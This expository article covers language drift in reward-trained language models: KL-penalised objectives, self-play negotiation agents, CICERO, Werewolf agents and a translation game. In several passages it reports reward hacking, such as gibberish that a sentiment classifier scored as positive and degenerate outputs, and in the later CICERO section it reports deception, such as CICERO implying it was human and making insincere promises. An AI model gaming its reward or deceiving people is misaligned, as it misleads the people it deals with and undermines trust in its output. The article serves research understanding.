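# Language drift and the alignment tax in reward-trained language models

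## Reward training, self-play and the KL penalty

Language drift is the movement of a language model's output away from human language, in form or meaning, during reward training. A drifting model may pad its answers, repeat itself, switch languages mid-sentence, or use an ordinary word in a sense no reader would guess. Developers usually try to limit drift, most often by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Limiting drift incurs an alignment tax, which is what a model loses elsewhere when people train it to behave as they want.

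### Examples and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over replies to any prompt, and using the model means sampling a reply from that distribution. In reward training, the model is called the policy.

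Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a set of example replies, so the model's wording moves towards that of the examples. Policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, instead has the model write its own replies. A scorer gives each reply a number, and the update makes replies that score above a baseline more probable and the others less probable, so a reply's wording affects the update only through its score.

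The reward can come from a game played with a partner. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) had one model describe a picture to another, which then had to pick that picture out of a pair. Both models got the same reward, positive for a right choice and negative for a wrong one. Training of this sort is self-play when the partner (or opponent, or judge) is a copy of the model or a second model learning alongside it. A partner that is still learning can adapt to a new code. For example, if the describer starts to write "bear" for every picture with a tree in it, the listener will learn to pick the picture with the tree, and the reward will be as high as before. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore also tried a listener trained on human captions and then frozen, which they expected to lead to less drift.

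In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which replies people prefer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a passage, fitted a network to those choices, and trained the policy using the network's predictions as the reward. Wording affects this reward because people react to it, but only in the way the network has learned to score it. A network fitted to between 5,000 and 60,000 choices will have gaps and odd biases, the best known of which is a bias toward length.

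Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to compare the model's final answer with the right one. In the version that Sullivan and Koller (2026) analyse in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Nothing scores the chain of thought, which is the working the model writes before its answer. Two chains of thought that lead to the right answer equally often get the same reward on average, even if one is in clear English and the other is in fragments.

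A reward that ignores wording leaves agents free to change their language. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) illustrates this with an invented message. One agent has to tell another about two elephants and a lion, and if "floopy globber" gets the right result from the partner, it receives the same reward as the English would. Such a reward could in principle leave the wording unchanged. In practice, each update alters the weights that hold the model's knowledge of English, and nothing keeps them close to their original values. Lazaridou and colleagues describe the result as catastrophic forgetting of the core knowledge of language.

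### What counts as drift, and what counts as tax

Researchers define language drift differently. Sullivan and Koller reserve the term for language that is new but coherent, which excludes a model that repeats one token because a faulty scorer rates it highly. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, treat language drift, alignment tax and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) as names for one phenomenon. The broader definition is more useful for comparing cases, since a reader can't always tell nonsense from a private code. Within it, Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish problems with grammar (structural drift), word meaning (semantic drift) and how a listener interprets the message (pragmatic drift).

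Merging drift with the tax is less helpful, because "tax" already covers two different losses. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the word for the worry that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones. They tested this without reward training, by placing fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before each task. Small models then wrote worse Python code, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code, so the tax can be negative. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the term in the same sense for lower scores on reading and translation tests after RLHF.

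The other loss is the reward given up to keep the language human. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write that when a policy has to stay near its starting point, "some reward needs to be sacrificed" almost always. For answer checkers, Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on drift, as they define it, lowers the highest expected reward the policy can reach. A stronger restraint should, other things equal, preserve more of the model's old abilities but earn less reward, which lowers the tax in Askell's sense and raises it in this one.

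### The penalised objective

The standard remedy keeps a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reward training, and charges the policy for moving away from it. Write π for the policy, ρ for the reference and r for the reward. Training then maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

where y stands for the replies that the policy writes. KL(π ‖ ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over those replies: the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes a reply than the reference does. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and the coefficient β sets the price per nat. Nobody has to sum over every possible reply, because subtracting β · log(π(y)/ρ(y)) from the reward of each sampled reply gives the same thing on average.

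Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) were early to use this penalty in sequence generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, they took it from a branch of control theory and applied it to melodies. They trained a network on 30,000 songs, froze a copy, and rewarded the network for obeying rules of melody while penalizing it for its distance from the copy. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost nothing. A version that they trained on the rules alone drifted so far that, judged by the frozen copy's probabilities, its notes looked like random picks from the 38 options.

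The same team also trained a network to write the chemical formulas of drug-like molecules. The network could exploit the reward by writing long strings of carbon atoms, which scored unrealistically well on one measure. The KL penalty was little help, probably because carbon was already highly likely under the frozen copy, and the team had to add further penalties by hand.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method from Jaques and colleagues to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a learned reward. When they left out the penalty and used a classifier of positive sentiment as the reward, the policy continued quite different passages from novels with the same gibberish. It began "These These These sound flowed instantly", and the classifier rated it 99.97% positive.

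A better classifier would have removed that particular gibberish, but Korbak and colleagues argue that even a perfect reward wouldn't remove the underlying problem. The model that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Even if that text really is the best, the model is a poor language model because it can write nothing else.

With the penalty in place, the optimum has an exact form:

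π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β · log Z. When this is substituted into the objective, the terms in ρ cancel, leaving β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy does not affect log Z, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

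### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, a plain answer and a padded one. The reference model gives the plain answer with probability 0.9 and the padded one with probability 0.1. The reward model scores the plain answer 1 and the padded one 2.

With β = 1, the plain answer has weight 0.9 × e¹ ≈ 2.45 and the padded one has weight 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the padded answer's share of the total is about 0.23. With β = 0.25, the exponents become 4 and 8, the weights become about 49 and 298, and the padded answer's share rises to about 0.86.

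| | Plain | Padded | Average reward | KL(π ‖ ρ), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| Optimum with β = 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.86 | 1.6 |
| Optimum with no penalty | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.3 |

The fourth column shows the tax in the sense of reward given up. The highest possible average is 2, so β = 1 gives up 0.77 and β = 0.25 gives up 0.14, though here the lower reward does not make the output worse for readers who dislike padding.

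Suppose instead that the rare reply explains its reasoning, which readers want, and the reward model scores it 2 for that. Every number in the table stays the same, but the penalty now holds back an improvement, because it limits distance from the reference whether or not readers like the change. The penalty is also small when the model exaggerates a habit that the reference already has. Going from one padded answer in ten to only padded answers gives a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, while always giving a reply that the reference would write once in a million times gives 13.8. On this reckoning, a KL penalty should do more to prevent invented codes than wordiness.

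How much the KL penalty limits either problem depends on the scale of the reward as well as on β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it, so the row for β = 0.25 also describes β = 1 with rewards of 4 and 8. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's own text, and for one summarising task they set β to 0.03. With that β, if one reply's reward is 0.41 higher than another's, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about a million. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, as theirs did by a clear margin in a test where they could estimate it. That shortfall may restrain a policy about as much as the penalty does.

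*Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 analysis of training risks, reports from experience that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance from its starting point. The penalties can increase the measured reward at a given distance without increasing what the reward was supposed to measure. Noukhovitch and colleagues add that every known method fails if training goes on long enough, so developers stop early anyway.

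An accident at OpenAI clearly showed that a policy can write fluently while producing text that people rate as very bad. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, in such a way that the policy still stayed close to natural language. The researchers had told their labellers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so overnight the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English, whatever the prompt.

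Lamparth and colleagues tried penalising an unwanted feature directly. They added a length penalty when training a small Llama model with RLHF and a KL penalty. The answers got shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though multiple-choice scores held steady. Training without the length penalty had not changed confidence or accuracy, so the length penalty caused the change. The reward model still gave higher scores to other features that correlate with length, and the policy moved towards those.

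### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. Suppose people write "so" and "therefore" equally often, while a model writes "so" 999 times in 1,000 and "therefore" once. KL(people ‖ model) averages over what people write, half of which is very improbable under the model, so it is about 2.8 nats. KL(model ‖ people) averages over what the model writes, nearly all of which is common among people too, so it is only about 0.7 nats. If the model's probability of writing "therefore" falls to one in a million, KL(people ‖ model) rises to about 6.2 nats, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, while KL(model ‖ people) stays at about 0.7.

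If the model instead uses a made-up connective half the time, where people write "so" 999 times in 1,000 and the made-up word once, the figures swap. KL(model ‖ people) is 2.8 and KL(people ‖ model) is 0.7. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual names for the two directions. Forward KL, with the data first, is "mass-covering" because the model has to keep some probability on everything in the data. Reverse KL, with the model first, is "mode-seeking" because the model can concentrate on one common way of writing and drop the rest.

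The penalty in RLHF is reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ reference), which heavily penalises text that the reference would hardly ever write but only lightly penalises a shrinking range of expression. Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL, KL(data ‖ model), as both Korbak and colleagues and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explain. This heavily penalises a model for assigning low probability to human text. Developers can also use forward KL as a penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two on a small Qwen model and finds that reverse KL works better there, probably because forward KL keeps more variety than is useful for mathematical reasoning.

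Sullivan and Koller define language drift in the forward direction, as KL(human language ‖ model), averaged over prompts. Nobody can compute this value because the full distribution of human language is unknown, and they use it only as a fixed reference point in proofs. The direction still matters when comparing their results with a training log. If a model has stopped using "therefore" altogether, its drift is infinite by their definition, while the reverse penalty against a reference that writes as people do would be 0.7 nats.

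## Game-playing agents that separate strategy from wording

In 2017 a team at Facebook AI Research trained two agents to bargain with each other in English. When both agents learned at once, their English broke down, so the team froze one of them and kept training the other on human dialogues. Later researchers tried a more thorough remedy, using the reward to train an agent's choices, such as which price to offer, and leaving the wording to a component that the reward does not train.

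### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) gave two agents a shared pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls) to divide. Each agent had its own private values for the items, so a book might be worth 6 points to one and 3 to the other, but the whole pool was worth 10 points to each. The agents exchanged messages until one marked the deal as done, and then each separately wrote down who got what. Both scored zero if their answers differed or if they gave up, which the rules allowed after ten turns.

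The imitation stage used 5,808 dialogues between paid online workers. A recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time, learned to predict every token of a dialogue from one person's point of view, and then the final division. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily when bargaining.

In the self-play stage, the network practised against a copy of itself. Its reward was its own score, with the running average of past scores as the baseline. When both copies learned, their wording moved away from human language. Lewis and colleagues mention this without giving figures, but Snopes reprints a sample in which one agent wrote "Balls have zero to me" and then kept repeating "to me".

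The team froze the partner after the imitation stage and gave the learning agent one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. Facebook said in its announcement that the supervised training was meant to stop the algorithm from developing its own language.

Some drift remained. Lewis and colleagues measured it with perplexity, which is higher when a model gives human text lower probability. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On unseen dialogues, perplexity rose from 5.47 after imitation to 5.86 after self-play. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log(probability) over human tokens, so its increase equals the increase in KL(people ‖ model), about 0.07 nats per token. Lewis and colleagues note that the rise may reflect different choices about what to say rather than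 worse English.

They also tried a planning method called rollouts. Before each turn, the agent samples ten candidate messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the message with the best average score. The table gives the agent's average score first and its opponent's second, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Agent | Against the imitation model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
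|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Self-play | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Self-play with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Self-play raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the frozen partner but lowered it by 0.4 against people, who often preferred no deal to a deal with a stubborn opponent. The agent with both self-play and rollouts also had longer conversations with people, averaging 7.2 turns compared with 5.3 for the imitation model, partly because it tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. It also tended to open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, such openings usually come just before the end, so the agent may have learned that offers phrased this way are accepted. The words are ordinary English, but people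 found this use of them frustrating. It looks like what Lazaridou and colleagues call pragmatic drift.

Rollouts already roughly separate strategy from wording, since they change no weights and the imitation model writes every candidate. The agent can only send one of its ten samples, so no sentence can become more than ten times as likely as before. That caps the KL divergence from the imitation model at log 10, or about 2.3 nats per message. Even with this limit, imitation with rollouts scored slightly higher than self-play when playing the frozen partner and did clearly better when playing people.

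### The shutdown story

In July 2017 several news outlets reported that Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm because they had invented a language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) mocked the coverage, which included The Sun's question "Are machines taking over?" Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team had stopped some experiments because it wanted bots that could talk to people, and had then changed the training. Lewis's co-author Dhruv Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a post reported by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

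It is harder to settle whether the agents had a language. Batra suggested that repetition could stand for a number, so that saying "the" five times would mean five copies of an item. Lewis said that "in some sense" they had a simple language, while The Register described them as hardly speaking one at all. The sample is equally good evidence for a private code and for a network stuck in a loop. To distinguish the two, someone would have to change the number of repetitions and see whether the partner then divided the items differently.

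### Rewarding acts instead of words

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, split the negotiator into three parts. If a buyer offers $150 for a television listed at $275, a parser with hand-written rules reduces the message to *propose(150)*. A manager, a small network trained on sequences of such acts, picks the next act, perhaps *counter(245)*. A generator then looks up sentences that people wrote in similar positions, samples one of the closest matches and fills in the price.

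Reinforcement learning trains only the manager, whose vocabulary consists of fewer than ten kinds of act and rounded prices, so reward can't cause the system to make up words or produce broken sentences. The acts are deliberately coarse. For instance, *inform* marks an answer to a question without specifying the answer, so the generator also needs the conversation as input.

He and colleagues compared this system with a network trained directly on words. They used three rewards in separate runs: the agent's own profit, an equal outcome for both sides, and the number of messages. People then bargained with each agent over goods from the classified-ads site Craigslist and rated how well it showed reasonable human behaviour on a scale from 1 to 5.

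| Training | Words | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Rewarded for profit | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Rewarded for equal outcomes | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Rewarded for more messages | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Human partners scored 4.3. Three sentences made up 82% of what the word-level agent trained for profit wrote, and the other two word-level agents each wrote only three different sentences. When rewarded for more messages, the word-level agent repeated generic sentences until its partner named a price, whereas the act-level agent put off making offers and asked more questions. When the act-level agent played the buyer, 42% of its messages were questions, compared with 30% for other models.

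The word-level agents already had a frozen partner, so freezing the partner is not enough to keep the language varied. But He and colleagues left out the supervised updates that Lewis and colleagues had mixed in. Their experiment shows that separating strategy from wording works better than word-level training with a frozen partner alone, but not how it compares with the 2017 combination of a frozen partner and supervised updates.

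Separating strategy from wording did not keep the strategy humanlike. After training for profit, the act-level agent reached a deal with people only 22% of the time, down from 84% before. When it got a deal, it got exactly the price it wanted. The training reward was −1 for no deal, so its average reward with people works out at about −0.56, compared with −0.11 before reinforcement learning. The simulated partner usually gave in when the agent repeated the same offer a few times, but real people got annoyed. He and colleagues got a better result with an agent in which a learned model chose the kind of act and a hand-written rule set the price, always splitting the difference in counter-offers. It reached deals 75% of the time and had the highest rating of any system in the test, 3.6.

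### Planned moves as intents in CICERO

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at the same time. Players need allies, but nothing binds them to their promises. Meta's agent for the game, CICERO, sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, so it had far more chances to make a mistake than a bargaining bot. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) connects a planner to a dialogue model through intents, which are sets of planned moves for CICERO and the player it is writing to. Given an intent in which CICERO enters Bulgaria with its partner's support, the dialogue model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

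The dialogue model had 2.7 billion parameters and learned by imitation from 12.9 million messages in games between people. To teach it to follow intents, the team had to label each message with one. To produce the labels, they trained another network on exchanges that seemed honest and had it predict what both players would do if the conversation ended there. The players' actual moves were a poor guide to intent because players lie and change their minds. In a small test, 97% of the predicted labels matched the message, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

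The planner uses an algorithm called piKL. It assumes that each player i looks for a distribution over moves, πᵢ, that maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the expected value of the position, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' choices, and τᵢ is a model of how people move, given the board and the conversation. This has the same form as the penalised objective in the previous section, with λ in place of β and τ in place of the reference model, except that the probabilities belong to moves and not to sentences. At each step the algorithm weights a move by τᵢ · exp(Q/λ), where Q is the move's estimated value, and averages the result with its earlier predictions.

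Self-play needs such an anchor even without dialogue. An earlier agent that was superhuman in two-player Diplomacy did badly in games with several people because it had learned habits that didn't suit human allies. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore used the penalty during self-play, which included no dialogue. CICERO used a smaller λ for its own moves than for its predictions of other players' moves. It therefore predicted that others would play like humans, but could choose a less humanlike move itself when that move was better. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a similar arrangement.

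CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

Intents also brought the dialogue model closer to human text. Its perplexity on human messages was 7.94 when it was given the board and 7.70 when it was also given the intent. In contrast, the agent built by Lewis and colleagues became worse at predicting human messages as it learned to win. CICERO's dialogue model receives strategy as information about what to say, and no update rewards the model for winning.

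### Choosing among statements in Werewolf

A Diplomacy move fits into a short code, but in the party game Werewolf most of the strategy is in what players say. Two of the seven players are secretly werewolves, who remove one player each night. Each day, all the players talk and vote to remove a suspect. The other five include a seer, who can check one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player. A werewolf might pretend to be the seer and make up a result. A fixed list of acts can't cover every such lie.

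In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to infer who is likely to be lying and then write several statements that differ in strategy. A small separate network picks one. They trained only this network with reinforcement learning, much as Lazaridou and colleagues trained a model to choose among samples from a frozen captioner.

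The choice is trained because language models choose badly even when they reason well. In 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 worked out every time that it should pick at random, but still played rock too often. The same weakness appeared in Werewolf. Against opponents that used the full system, the language model won 61% of games as the werewolves and 23% as the villagers when it chose among its own proposals. When the trained network chose instead, the win rates were 70% and 30%.

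Xu and colleagues also recruited 160 people to play. Playing with six humans, the agent won 52% of its games, the same share as a human in its place. An agent without the trained chooser won 42%. Each figure has an error of five to eight percentage points, so the agent's match with human performance is only approximate.

A frozen language model limits the strategies as well as the wording, because the chooser can't select a statement that the model never proposes. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, addresses this with Latent Space Policy Optimization, a method that repeats three steps.

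The first step turns speech into a short list of strategies. The language model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, plays against itself and proposes several statements at each turn. Another model converts each statement into a vector, so that statements with similar meanings lie close together. A standard clustering method then groups the statements. One group for the werewolves might contain different ways of claiming to be the seer.

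The second step solves a smaller game in which a player chooses a group instead of a sentence. The solver, counterfactual regret minimization, comes from research on poker. For each group a, it keeps a running total of regret:

Rₜ(a) = Rₜ₋₁(a) + u(a) − u(σₜ)

u(a) is what the player would have earned by choosing group a, and u(σₜ) is what its current strategy earned. The solver shifts the strategy towards groups with high regret, which the player should have used more often, and repeats until the strategy settles.

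The third step uses the result to train the language model. Each turn in the recorded games has several candidate statements, and the regret values of their groups determine which ones to prefer. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies, makes the preferred statement more probable relative to the rejected one. The updated model then proposes new statements, and the cycle repeats.

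In the first round, one group of the werewolves' statements gave away the speaker's role. That group later disappeared and new ones appeared, such as statements that defended a fellow werewolf by casting suspicion on someone else. Over three rounds, the agent's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 54% to 73% as the werewolves and from 18% to 27% as the villagers.

The third step removes part of the protection that separation provides, because game results now change the weights that produce the sentences. The results are used only as preferences between statements the model has already written, which should slow any drift. But Xu and colleagues report wins and correct guesses about other players' roles, which would not show whether the English had become stranger.

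### Training the language model on the game itself

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained a single model to play both sides of a game, without a separate planner. In the game, Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get a defender to say it by accident. The defender tries to work out the word and has one chance to guess it. Training on the results updates all of the model's weights. The aim was to improve the model's reasoning in general, so a separate planner would not have helped.

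Four parts of the training limit language drift. Before self-play, the model imitates games played by GPT-4, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. During self-play, a second KL penalty limits how far it moves from a copy made at the start of each round. Every update also includes some ordinary instruction-following examples. Finally, the model learns only from the winner's side of each game, because lowering the probability of the loser's messages made training unstable and could damage the model's general language ability.

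These restraints are weaker than they appear. The copy is replaced each round, so the second penalty never penalizes the total distance from the original model. The instruction examples stay fixed, but GPT-3 wrote their answers. Together with the imitation stage, they tie the model more to the English of other language models than to human English.

After three rounds, the average score on eight tests rose from 49.2 to 52.6 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and from 54.2 to 56.8 for a 13-billion-parameter Baichuan model. Baichuan showed a small alignment tax on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where its score fell from 59.0 to 57.8. Training it on the instruction examples alone lowered that score to about 52.

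Messages and games both became shorter over the rounds. Cheng and colleagues attribute the shorter games to their reward, which encourages players to win in fewer turns but does not directly encourage shorter messages. The published samples remain readable English, although in one game from the last round the attacker asks the same long question twice in a row.

The kind of game may matter as much as the restraints. In Adversarial Taboo, whatever helps one player hurts the other, so neither gains by agreeing on a private code. In the item-division game, both players score zero unless they understand the deal the same way, and a private code would work as well as English. If this is right, self-play should be most likely to cause language drift in games where the players need to cooperate.

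### What the interface leaves out

CICERO's planner could control only what its intents could express. Those intents consisted of moves, so it could not plan to ask a question, explain itself or reveal a fact at a useful moment. It also judged messages by their effect on the current turn, not on relationships over the whole game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found the effects of these limits in CICERO's messages, which were less persuasive and more transactional than those of top human players, who build alliances. People could also reliably identify CICERO as an AI, although its league opponents had not done so during their games, possibly because they had only five minutes per turn.

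Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents, including ones that set a message's tone. Such intents are harder to label in human messages, harder for a planner to choose, and more likely to give the dialogue model a combination absent from its training data. In Werewolf, Xu and colleagues tested a CICERO-like agent that had 13 preset acts, such as claiming to be the seer. It won 44% of its games, compared with 50% for their own agent. This is consistent with the idea that a fixed list reduces reward somewhat, but the margins of error are as large as the gap.

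The wording can also contradict the plan. Experts checked unfiltered messages from CICERO's dialogue model in 126 positions and found that about 7% were inconsistent with the intended moves. Bakhtin and colleagues added a filter for such messages. In a test on about 1,000 messages, it caught 65% of the bad ones and threw out 24% of all messages. Other filters removed nonsense and messages that would give away too much to an enemy.

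None of this controls statements about anything other than moves. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people, describes a player asking CICERO where it had been after an absence. CICERO's reply implied that it was a person with a girlfriend. Intents specify only moves, so they could not have prompted or prevented this reply, which fluently imitated what players write to each other.

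The survey also describes a game in which CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England and then offered England its protection. Bakhtin and colleagues had designed the agent to be largely honest, and each message depended on the moves it planned for the current turn. But the intents for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, and the planner did not check them. CICERO could therefore make a promise about a later turn that sounded sincere but did not match any plan.

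## A translation game in which the agents' English decays

In the bargaining games, no message had a single correct wording, so researchers judged the agents' English by its perplexity or by how people reacted to it. Lee and colleagues built a game in which every message can be compared with a human version. One network translates French into English, a second translates that English into German, and the reward depends only on the German.

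### Scoring the English in the middle

Both networks were small recurrent translators. Lee and colleagues first trained each of them on translated TED talks, then had them play the game with captions from 30,000 photographs. Every caption exists in French, English and German, but the networks saw only the French and the German during the game. The first network, the sender, read the French and wrote an English message m. Its reward was

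log p(German caption | m)

which is the log-probability that the second network, the receiver, gave to the correct German caption after reading m. The receiver went on learning to produce that caption from whatever the sender wrote.

Lee and colleagues scored both translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human translation. A fall in the English score shows drift, although an accurate paraphrase would lower it too.

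At first the messages became extremely long. The reward didn't encourage the sender to end a sentence, and it tended to repeat the same token. Excess length alone lowers BLEU, so the team cut each message off at the length of the French sentence. The scores below come from these shortened messages.

| Training | English message | German output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Sender frozen, receiver trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
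| Reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Reward and image score | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Reward and language-model score | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Reward and both scores | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training on reward alone raised the German score by 8 points and lowered the English score by 15. With the sender frozen, the receiver still gained 6 points in German by adapting to captions, so letting the English change added only about 2 of the 8 points.

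The two extra scores improved the German as well as the English, so keeping the English human-like did not reduce reward here. This does not contradict Sullivan and Koller's proof that limiting drift lowers reward. The proof concerns the best possible policy, and these networks were some way from it, since a translator of the same size that went straight from French to German scored 30.7. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra scores helped by keeping the messages within a smaller and more stable range of language.

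### Fluent English with the wrong meaning

One French caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. After training on reward alone, the sender's message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five times. The receiver still produced the German for "an older man", so it had probably learned to translate "teaching" as "man". Another sender used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human-written English used "child", although no training text connected the two words.

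Training on reward alone also flattened the distribution of words. The sender used the most common English words too rarely, probably because words like "to" give little information about what the German should be. Across the development set, which was kept out of training, it used 3,197 different tokens, compared with 3,046 in the human captions. But as its English drifted, its messages lost their grammar and became repetitive. About 35% of the tokens within a message were repeats, compared with 9% in the human captions.

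The language-model score was meant to restore the grammar by adding β · log q(m) to the reward, where q(m) is the probability that a separate model of English assigns to the message. With this term, the sender overused common function words and punctuation, especially quotation marks, which are frequent in language models' training text but rare in captions. Its vocabulary shrank to 2,438 tokens.

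In a test on the TED talks, the sender trained on reward alone reproduced 57% of the determiners (words like "the" or "a") in the human translations. Adding the language-model score raised this to 72%. The figure for nouns barely moved, from 38% to 39%, and the figure for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%.

Meaning can be lost in this way because the language model scores the English without the French as input. It would give a high score to "democracy is a political system" even if the French were about two elephants and a lion. Suppose the receiver has learned that "punk" means "child". The message "a punk is sitting on a rock" then gets the full game reward, and the language model lowers the total only because "punk" is an uncommon word. It would score a common but wrong word, such as "man", just as highly as "child".

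The image score addresses this gap by using a network to rate how well a message fits the photograph, so "punk" loses points when the picture shows a toddler. Alone, it did little to improve the English, since a message can fit a picture without being grammatical. Combined with the language-model score, it raised the figure for adjectives back to 33%, and Lee and colleagues found no more swapped words like "punk". Training the language model on captions instead of Wikipedia articles helped more, raising the English score from 21.6 to 25.1, while adding the images raised it by 2 points. Images are also unavailable for most of what people write about.

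Unlike Lee and colleagues' language model, the reference model in RLHF is conditioned on the prompt. A fluent sentence on the wrong subject is improbable under such a model, so the usual KL penalty should protect meaning better than their score did. Later experiments with KL penalties on this game did not test this, because they also used a language model that was not conditioned on the French.

### Imitation as a filter

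*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) borrows a remedy from research on how human languages evolve. In that research, each generation learns the language from a limited number of examples produced by the previous generation. Regular patterns survive because a learner can work them out from a few examples, while irregular ones tend to disappear.

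Seeded iterated learning starts from a sender and a receiver that have learned from human translations, and repeats the following steps:

1. Copy the current pair, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the game reward for 4,000 steps, during which their English may drift.
3. Have the teacher sender translate French captions, always choosing its most probable next word.
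4. Train the student sender to imitate those messages for only 200 steps.
5. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver to understand it for 300 steps.

The student sender never receives a reward and improves at the game only by copying a teacher that did. It starts each imitation phase from its own weights, which the latest round of reward training did not change. In 200 steps it can pick up habits common to many of the teacher's messages, such as the vocabulary of captions, but it has little chance to memorise odd strings that appear in a few.

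Lu and colleagues checked this explanation in several ways. In most rounds, a language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's, although the student had learned only from the teacher. When they stopped the procedure partway and continued with reward alone, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising. In a simpler game with an artificial language, they had the student copy the teacher's full probabilities instead of its top choices. Longer imitation then made the language worse, as one would expect if a more exact copy retains more of the drift.

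The filter should work less well on drift that is regular. If a teacher always wrote "punk" for "child", its student could easily learn the substitution. The results fit this limitation. Over training, the students' English became more probable under a language model, but a network that picked the matching photograph from twenty did no better with their messages than with the original sender's.

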